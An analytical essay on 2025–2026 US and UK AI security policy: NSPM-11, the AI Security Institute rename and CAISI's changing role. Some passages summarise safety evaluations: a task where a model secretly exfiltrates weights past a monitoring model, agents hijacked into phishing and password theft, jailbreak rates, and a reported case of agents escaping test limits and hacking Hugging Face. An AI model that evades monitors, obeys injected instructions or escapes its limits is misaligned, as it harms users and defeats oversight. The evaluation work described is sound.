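Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office but left NSM-25 in force. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, had said before the inauguration that parts of the memorandum might survive, because national security policy often carries over between presidents and some of it resembled policy from Trump's first term. In Just Security's 2025 podcast *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, Rosen noted that the memorandum was "so far" still in place. It stayed in place until 5 June 2026.

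It is harder to tell how much of the memorandum officials carried out. Most of the important deadlines fell under Trump. The NSA and the Department of Energy had until 21 February 2025 to develop their classified tests, and agencies had until 22 April to adopt the Framework's safeguards. US AISI's first annual report was due on 21 July, by which time the institute had become CAISI, with a revised remit. Most of the required documents were internal, so outsiders have had little way to check whether agencies produced them. NSM-25's formal survival is therefore poor evidence that its safeguards worked.

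More is known about the rules for civilian agencies, which Biden had wanted the Framework to match as closely as possible. In April 2025 Trump's White House budget office issued new rules, known as M-25-21, that kept much of the Biden-era approach to risk but weakened transparency. According to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), they still required a chief AI officer and risk management for high-impact AI. The ACLU found that monitoring, appeals and human oversight had also survived, but that agencies no longer had to give people express notice of adverse decisions made by AI.

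### How NSPM-11 differs

Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance, replacing the memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum has four aims: adopting AI faster, adapting commercial systems, ensuring that they work and remain under government control, and holding commanders and agency heads accountable for their use.

| Subject | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
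|---|---|---|
| Testing for public risks before release | US AISI leads unclassified tests; the NSA and Department of Energy run classified ones | Not covered; Trump dealt with it in a separate order of 2 June 2026 |
| Testing of AI for security agencies' own use | Each agency, under the Framework | The Pentagon, through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence write common methods |
| Rights | Specific bans, high-impact uses and required safeguards | General duties to respect the Constitution, civil liberties and privacy law; a new governance policy due within 90 days |
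| Civilian institute | Main contact for developers | Not mentioned |

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* presents differing conclusions from two former officials. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that Biden sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for testing and that Trump has brought the testing in-house. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change" in policy for the security agencies.

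Horowitz has the stronger case on the agencies' own use of AI. Agencies already tested systems for their own use under NSM-25, and both presidents wanted faster adoption, more computing power and a human chain of command. Nguyen's comparison partly confuses this testing with US AISI's separate job of looking for dangers in models that the public would use. But he is right that the civilian role has shrunk. Trump did not address NSPM-11 to the Commerce Secretary, and mentioned neither the Commerce Department nor CAISI in it.

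The order of 2 June matters more for testing before release. It asks companies to submit advanced models up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, according to FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*, and it lets the NSA director decide which models the framework covers. Under NSM-25, the NSA tested models alongside a civilian lead agency and had no such power. When Trump rescinded NSM-25, CAISI lost the charter that Biden had given it, though Trump did not abolish the institute.

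The two documents also differ on safety and rights. Biden defined "AI safety" broadly, as reducing harm to individuals and society from misuse, accidents and unintended behaviour, and separately defined "AI security". Trump defined only "AI security". Biden wrote about discrimination and harmful bias, while Trump forbade the security agencies to use AI to "embed ideological bias", censor free speech or carry out unlawful surveillance.

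EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 contains nothing comparable to the Framework. It also criticises a reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the United States. The distinction matters in practice because the Framework had treated AI that informs immigration and asylum decisions as high-impact.

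A new policy may partly address EPIC's first objection. Trump gave officials until 3 September 2026 to write one for AI in national security systems and told them to follow the civilian rules in M-25-21 where appropriate. If they do, many of the safeguards for high-impact uses could return, but he did not require them to restore Biden's list of bans.

The administration defended the change in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), claiming that NSM-25 had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and fostered dependence on single vendors. The first charge is a political judgement about Biden's rules on rights and bias. The second has little support in the text of NSM-25, which called for "a wide range of AI systems" and a competitive market, though agencies may still have come to rely on one supplier in practice. That complaint arose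 from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which is also why Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict the use of their models.

Outside analysts disagree on whether US policy has become more cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift in priority from careful governance to rapid adoption. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes a more "custodial" stance in NSPM-11 and the order of 2 June. But *Speed Over Caution* compares Trump's rules for security agencies with Biden's, while Klare compares Trump's policy in 2026 with the relative freedom he gave companies in 2025. Both can be right, because in June 2026 Trump loosened the specific limits on how security agencies use AI and gave those agencies more influence over the companies that build it.

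## Why did the UK rename its AI Safety Institute, and what changed?

The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, four months before the United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of defence ministers, diplomats and military officers. He promised that the institute's work would not change, but critics saw a narrower remit and a turn towards defence.

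By late 2026 the institute still studied most of the dangers on its original list, including loss of control over AI, but had dropped bias and discrimination from its research. It had also built closer ties with security agencies and moved from a science department to the centre of government. It still had no legal power over AI companies.

### The announcement in Munich

In the press release announcing the change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, UK ministers said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

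Kyle created a criminal misuse team inside the institute to work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects was how to stop abusers using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) to assess the risks of frontier models. Its work on cyberattacks would draw on the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and on the Laboratory for AI Security Research. The government had expected the institute to use defence and national security experts from the beginning, so these changes were not a complete break.

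Kyle used stronger language in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, citing risks to the British people, their way of life and the country's sovereignty. He described state-sponsored hackers who wrote malicious code with AI, and criminals who stole $25 million by impersonating bank officials on a video call. He added that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic".

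This comes close to threat-based securitization, with hostile actors and a nation to protect. But Kyle did not ask for exceptional powers. He rejected "the doomsayers" and promised that the institute's tests would not be a barrier to the market.

He did say that Britain could not publicly discuss the results of some of the institute's tests, though it would share them with its allies. He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed, and these were the results he meant. He probably had Chinese models in mind, because he had mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, earlier in the speech.

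Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. He cited its work on AI assurance (checking that systems are safe and reliable) and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports remedies for bias and discrimination. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament made the same day, Kyle (2025) claimed that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

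The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. The government's new Sovereign AI unit negotiated the agreement, under which the two sides would share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he looked forward to exploring how government agencies could use the company's assistant, Claude, and that Anthropic would keep working with the institute on evaluations. The government was therefore promoting Anthropic's products while its own institute tested them for danger.

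### Did the work stay the same?

Kyle's claim about priorities is only partly accurate. The 2023 plan already covered weapons, cybercrime and loss of control, but it also covered biased outputs, which Kyle excluded.

The meaning of "AI security" had also changed. In 2023 ministers used it to mean protecting AI systems from attack. Kyle used it to mean protection from almost any grave danger that AI might create, including danger from the models themselves. Some of the disagreement about the renaming comes from this change in meaning. Rachovitsa, who defines AI security in roughly the older sense, argues that the institute now focuses only on security risks. If she is right, research on models that escape human control should have shrunk or stopped.

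The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, made a similar prediction in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It expected the institute to limit itself to harms with a clear perpetrator and to neglect systems that fail without one, for example in electricity grids or financial markets. It compared this to ignoring an aeroplane's safety and worrying only about the pilot.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the renaming, makes it possible to compare the old plan with the new one.

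| Area in the 2023 plan | After the renaming |
|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime and weapons | Separate programmes on cyber misuse and dual-use science, and a new one on criminal misuse |
| Societal impacts, such as bias, psychological effects and harm to democracy | Programmes on societal resilience and human influence; bias excluded |
| Strength of safeguards | Continued |
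| Loss of control | A programme on autonomous systems, later described as work on alignment, control and autonomy |

The institute clearly kept working on loss of control after the rename. Its researchers built 50 tasks to measure the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, a model has to finish a legitimate job while secretly extracting an AI model's weights, and another model tries to catch it. The team also borrowed methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, including fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards through the failures that could cause it. In a later list of research questions, the AI Security Institute asked how reliably AI systems behave as intended and how people can control systems that do not.

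For the new work on crime, researchers and government partners wrote requests for technical help with offences, such as how to embezzle money without alerting a company's internal controls. They sent reworded and repeated versions to a range of models, and had another model grade each reply as substantial help, unsubstantial help or a refusal. The researchers acknowledged that the tests used only text and single requests, and measured only whether a model complied. A model might do badly on such a test by giving a fluent answer about embezzlement that wouldn't help anyone commit it.

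The critics have a better case on social harms. Rachovitsa noticed that the institute's public materials had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and removed references to "unequal outcomes". The older phrase returned in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which has chapters on both societal impacts and loss of control. The programme on human influence also continued part of the 2023 plan by studying how AI could manipulate or deceive people.

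However, the AI Security Institute's publication categories are a poor guide to content. In February 2026 it published a framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime and filed it under "Societal Resilience". Anyone counting publications by category would record that work on crime as work on social harms.

Kyle did not give anyone else the job of testing frontier models for bias before their release. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports the development of remedies for bias, which is a different job. The fact-checking charity Full Fact was among those who objected to the narrower remit, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025).

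### Was it a turn towards defence?

The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the technology industry, saw the partnership with Dstl as the important part of the announcement. Khlaaf (2025), its chief AI scientist, thought it showed the government turning its attention to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. She warned that superficial checks made in the name of security could lead to such systems being approved before they were ready, and that adversaries might exploit their weaknesses or extract sensitive training data. She wanted independent evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry.

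The research agenda offers little support for the first part of her reading. None of its six programmes concerns the armed forces' own use of AI, and Kyle gave Dstl the narrower task of helping to assess what frontier models can do in dual-use science. Her point about independence is stronger, because the institute has an agreement with Anthropic and relies on companies for access.

Outsiders cannot fully check the defence side, though. The institute said in the agenda that its work was too sensitive for it to publish all its methods and objectives. In 2024 it had withheld the results of its biology tests, and now it also left out any description of its programme on dual-use science, the field it shares with Dstl. The institute has good reason to hide instructions that could help someone make a weapon, but a reader of the agenda cannot tell how much of the secrecy serves that purpose.

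The institute listed the rest of the UK government, the US government and national security bodies as the main recipients of its findings. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership on the "science of AI safety" as one on "AI security". The text, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, provides for sharing sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It also covers common standards, staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, all normal forms of cooperation between research bodies.

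### Money, staff and published work

The budget figures do not show which reading is right. The institute's predecessor started with £100 million in 2023. In November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced another £500 million, on top of £200 million from the last review of government spending (*Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). But this money was for AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing frontier AI, and the office did not specify the institute's share.

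Evidence on staff is just as imprecise. Kyle claimed in Munich that Britain had the largest government team working on AI capabilities and risks, and the institute later made a similar claim, but neither claim shows whether the team has grown. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with attracting top technical staff even though it pays less than private companies.

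Funding for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is more informative. In March 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the institute and other funders were distributing up to £27 million through the Alignment Project, which he presented as part of the government's response to a possible loss of control over AI (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). By comparison, the institute's Challenge Fund was worth £5 million and offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on subjects such as misuse and protecting critical systems from failure, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The £27 million came from a consortium, so not all of it was government spending. Still, the institute would have had little reason to organise the project if it were concerned only with criminals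 and hostile states.

The institute also continued to publish. Before the renaming, it and its US counterpart published joint reports on individual models. Its later trends report combined results from many models to show how their abilities had changed over time. In March 2026, a study it published with the security company Irregular found that evaluators can underestimate a model's hacking ability if they limit how much text the model may process. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and that several other national institutes use Inspect, its free evaluation software.

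The safest conclusion is that the institute continued its work on loss of control, expanded its work on crime and ended its work on bias. These sources do not give the share of work devoted to loss of control, misuse and social harms. They list programmes but not how many people work on each, and the institute withholds details of at least one.

### Who the institute answers to

The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology when Kyle renamed it. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up that department. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that the institute was to join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, while the research funding agency and the Sovereign AI unit went to a new business and science department. Narayan became AI minister and began to attend Cabinet.

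The institute therefore moved closer to political power, but it is still a civilian body in terms of who has authority over it, since it did not move to the Ministry of Defence or an intelligence agency. The break-up did weaken Kyle's assurance about bias, because the department that was supposed to handle bias no longer exists.

No statute gives the institute power over developers, so it still depends on voluntary agreements. These agreements proved fragile in September 2026. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies finished their own reviews. The testers regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

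British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. But according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute wrote in September that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him warning that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last.

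Parliament's oversight of the institute is also weak. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee complained that the institute had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months, and had then offered a date when members would be away. These scheduling problems don't amount to secrecy, but because no law defines the institute's duties, MPs must rely more on such meetings to find out what it does.

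### Paris and the missing AI bill

Kyle spoke in Munich days after the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the UK and the United States refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Rachovitsa treats the refusal and the new name as part of one shift away from AI safety, meant to align Britain with American priorities.

The timing is consistent with US influence on the UK, as is Kyle's praise in Munich for US companies for taking security risks seriously. Rachovitsa also reports that the two countries proposed a new name for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and that the network rejected it. But the UK renamed its institute before the United States did, so it could not have been copying the American institute's new name. It also helped lead two of the network's joint testing exercises that the United States skipped. The refusal is weak evidence of securitization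 because it gave no security agency any new power.

The missing legislation matters more for civilian oversight. The governing Labour Party promised in its election manifesto to ensure the safe development and use of frontier models. A witness quoted by UK Parliament complained that the government had delayed its consultation on a bill and planned for it to cover only "tomorrow's models, not today's". In the House of Lords in June 2026, a peer asked whether the government would have the institute develop red lines for AI systems deployed in the UK, including the government's own, and put them into the "promised AI Bill". In reply, the minister stressed the institute's good reputation with developers and early access to their models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

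Pressure for regulation grew that autumn. On 4 September, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Ten days later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee had been examining what regulation might be needed to protect human rights, a much wider question than the one Kyle had left to the institute.

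Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, objected that he had offered no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

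A second Commons committee then proposed a law with a regulator separate from the institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The regulator could order independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and prohibit a model's release. The institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers accountable to Parliament would decide which risks society should accept.

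These powers would be much stronger than any the institute has, but creating them this way would be evidence against securitization, because Parliament would debate the law, a civilian regulator would apply it, and the public would know who sets the limits and how to challenge them. Currently, companies and officials agree on access between themselves.

On 30 November Burnham emphasised the danger of AI more than Kyle had. He told MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point and that humans must always retain control. The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, had briefed him on the growing risks, and he asked them to publish their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors believed, though with great uncertainty,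 that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

This was closer to macrosecuritization than Kyle's speech, because Burnham wanted to protect people everywhere and not only in Britain. It also put loss of control at the centre of government policy, although some critics had expected the renamed institute to neglect that risk. He proposed mostly ordinary remedies: a Cabinet committee, international standards, independent checks and an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. He did not announce a law giving the institute access to frontier models.

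## What changed when the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI?

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Unlike British ministers, he did not replace "safety" with "security" in the name, but he narrowed the institute's testing to national security risks. CAISI remained a small civilian body that tested models with their developers' consent.

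The larger change came a year later, in June 2026, when President Trump ordered classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and appointed the director of the NSA to decide when a model is powerful enough to qualify for early government access. That month his administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments of models. By November the centre had a third name and no permanent director, and two former officials said its staff reported informally to the White House.

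### What Commerce kept, dropped and added

The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for CAISI. The table compares them with the 2023 plans for US AISI and the duties Biden gave it in NSM-25.

| Subject | Before June 2025 | Lutnick's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Within NIST, part of the Commerce Department | Kept |
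| Relations with companies | Voluntary agreements; main federal contact for developers | Kept |
| Testing | Leads unclassified tests | Kept |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Named | Kept, as examples of "demonstrable risks" |
| System autonomy | Named | Not named |
| Discrimination, privacy and other rights | Named | Not named |
| Adversaries' AI systems | Not named | Added: their capabilities, security flaws and possible use for foreign influence |
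| Foreign rules and standards | Joint testing with UK AISI | Added: guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation and ensure US dominance of AI standards |

The statement closely follows NSM-25 on how the centre should work, but differs on which risks it should look for. Lutnick may have left out autonomy because the statement focuses on "demonstrable" risks. Testers can show that a model solves hacking problems, while the danger that a model might escape human control depends more on predictions about future systems. However, he introduced his three risks with "such as", so he did not forbid tests of autonomy. As a press release, the statement also could not cancel the president's instructions in NSM-25, which stayed in force for another year.

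Some evidence points to continuity in the centre's work and staff. In *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, two people familiar with the centre's work described its frontier testing and research as continuing much as they had under Biden. Transformer also noted that Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety.

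Unlike Kyle in Britain, Lutnick did not announce that the institute would stop focusing on bias. He simply left rights and bias out.

The search for backdoors (hidden weaknesses that let an outsider take control of a system) that he added is ordinary security work. He also added opposition to foreign regulation, which is trade policy and fits poorly with testing. The same office now had to measure the dangers of American models and defend their makers against foreign governments that might want to restrict them because of those dangers.

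### "Under the guise of national security"

Lutnick complained in the statement that censorship and regulation had operated for too long "under the guise of national security", and he promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In securitization terms, he was calling for desecuritization. He accused earlier officials of using security to justify controls they could not have defended otherwise.

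Lutnick's complaint does not describe US AISI well. The institute wrote voluntary guidance, tested models by agreement and could not stop a release. Lutnick gave no example of censorship. Biden's reporting requirement, which rested on defence law, fits the complaint better, but the institute did not issue it, and Trump had already revoked the order behind it.

Lutnick then made security claims himself, saying that CAISI would keep commercial AI "secure to our national security standards". Three of its six tasks concerned foreign AI systems or foreign governments. He therefore accepted national security as a reason to test American models and distrust Chinese ones, but not to restrict American companies.

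This position is consistent for someone who thinks the main danger is a rival overtaking the United States. It also moves the language from risk towards threat, since under NSM-25 the institute was supposed to look for dangerous abilities in any frontier model, whoever built it. But Lutnick announced no emergency and claimed no new power. The renaming changed almost nothing on the other four tests of securitization (authority, legal instrument, classification and ordinary rules).

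### The Action Plan and the DeepSeek evaluation

In America's AI Action Plan, issued in July 2025, Trump made Chinese models a priority and directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the plan also gave CAISI the lead on national security assessments and a place in a wider "AI evaluations ecosystem". Regulators were to explore using evaluations when applying existing law to AI. This instruction points away from securitization because it would connect testing to the everyday work of civilian agencies.

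CAISI's first major product under the plan appeared on 30 September 2025. For NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, its staff compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). They used 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. The main findings were:

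- **Ability.** The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and cyber tasks it solved over 20% more tasks.
- **Cost.** One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks.
- **Hijacking.** Testers gave AI agents malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to obey. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.
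- **Jailbreaks.** With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- **Political content.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The jailbreak result is the most useful for judging danger because it involves plainly harmful requests and gives both rates. However, known jailbreaks also usually defeated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards in 2024. The tests differed, but weak safeguards were clearly not unique to Chinese models, and American developers may have fixed theirs sooner.

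Other findings are more limited than they seem. A twelvefold difference in hijacking could mean rates of 1% and 12%, or 5% and 60%, which would pose very different practical dangers. The cost comparison applies to only one American model. Price and popularity are also more about competition than safety, yet NIST listed both among DeepSeek's failings or the reasons to worry about it, reporting that downloads of the company's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

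Lutnick used the results to advertise American AI, declaring that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The US and UK institutes had not named a winner in their 2024 reports. A bad score for DeepSeek may be accurate, but an evaluator that also has to promote American AI will find it harder to convince anyone outside the United States. However, CAISI published its findings about a supposed adversary's technology, whereas an intelligence agency would probably have kept them secret.

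### Money, directors and access to models

The centre has had little money for this work. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer put it at about $15 million for 2026, because it included half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer also estimated that UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The estimates are compatible, since both imply a UK AISI budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The Associated Press also reported departures from the centre but did not say how many people had left.

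CAISI's leadership was also unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. Tom's Hardware reported that he had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST then became acting director as well.

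CAISI nevertheless gained access to more models. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to match the Action Plan. By then, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could measure capabilities that safeguards might otherwise hide.

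The new agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, though Lutnick had assigned CAISI only unclassified evaluations a year earlier. Staff from across the government could take part, and a group of national security experts from several agencies gave regular feedback. Security agencies had helped with the o1 tests in 2024, but CAISI was now preparing to do some classified work itself.

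Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department deleted the section of its website on the three new agreements that same month, without explanation, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Officials have given no reason, so this loss of openness does not yet count as secrecy on security grounds.

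On 25 June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reported that the bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some legislators had discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon, partly because the Commerce Department's duty to promote business could conflict with safety. Moving it to the Pentagon would put its AI testing under a military department through ordinary legislation.

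### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Anthropic prompted the White House to act. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the company limited the release of its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit software flaws, which alarmed officials. In late May, Trump postponed signing an AI executive order even though the White House had invited leading AI executives to attend (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June.

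The text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with five steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified benchmarks of what AI models can do in cyber operations. They had 60 days, until 1 August.
2. The NSA director determines the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
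3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30 days count back from the date a company gives a model to selected early users, not from its public release. Suppose a company plans to give a new model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October so that they can find and fix their own weaknesses first. The company could give the government access from 1 September. Trump set no timetable for public release, which might come weeks later or never.

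Trump also had the Treasury form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Most of the order is about this kind of defence, and it does not cover biological weapons, loss of control or discrimination. A model that was harmless in cyber operations but good at designing pathogens would fall outside the scheme.

The civilian centre, CAISI, has only a small place in the order, which does not name it. Officials had to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, when they designed the benchmarks and the framework. But the NSA director does not have to consult Commerce or NIST before deciding which models qualify. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR Group compared the order with its May draft and found that the draft had left the Commerce Secretary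 out of the consultations. The draft had also allowed 90 days of access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

The scheme is voluntary. Trump wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), cautioned that the order, though voluntary in form, creates a substantial new system for reviewing models before release.

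The ban on licensing also limits only what officials may do under that one section and leaves their powers under other laws alone. By July the administration had used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer. A company deciding whether to volunteer has to consider that the same government can take its product off the market by other means.

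The export controls are stronger evidence of exceptional treatment than the order, but they do not show that security agencies had taken control. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, and Transformer's account of who decided does not mention the Pentagon or the NSA. Transformer attributed the outcome to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, the Treasury Secretary, Lutnick and business leaders. CAISI had apparently tested the model a few days before Anthropic took it offline, and its director had briefings on what the model could do. But political advisers pushed the civilian experts aside, and CAISI's findings seem to have had little effect.

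### A framework nobody outside can read

On 3 August, an official told CBS News that the voluntary framework was complete (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The next day, government staff went through it with AI companies in Washington. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people who said the White House would show the details only to companies that took part. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements after the meeting.

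There are sensible reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A published hacking benchmark could help attackers, and developers could train their models on the questions. But Trump's order requires secrecy only for the benchmarks, while the framework also covers other matters, including how companies take part and how partners get early access. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics warned the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Smaller developers also cannot plan for a threshold they have never seen.

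In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). He did not say which companies were participating. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed ways to strengthen the order in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), arguing that people should not have to accept powerful AI on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

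CAISI has a role in the scheme, but the secrecy makes it hard to say what that role is. Transformer reported in July that it would be "crucial", but CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report from 12 October, confirmed only that CAISI had a role. The companies' separate agreements with CAISI also give it access to their models. Still, Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found some that the companies did not mention, but outsiders cannot check without its reports.

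By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had decided to call AI "super intelligence". The appointments that month are better evidence of how AI is overseen than the new name. Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. The force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff. Its other leaders are a Pentagon technology official and the heads of two civilian agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

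Trump has also repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", which is hard to fit into the 1998 theory of securitization. It fits Bigo's account of security professionals better, because the NSA gained influence over AI through its expertise and classified tests while the president played down the danger.

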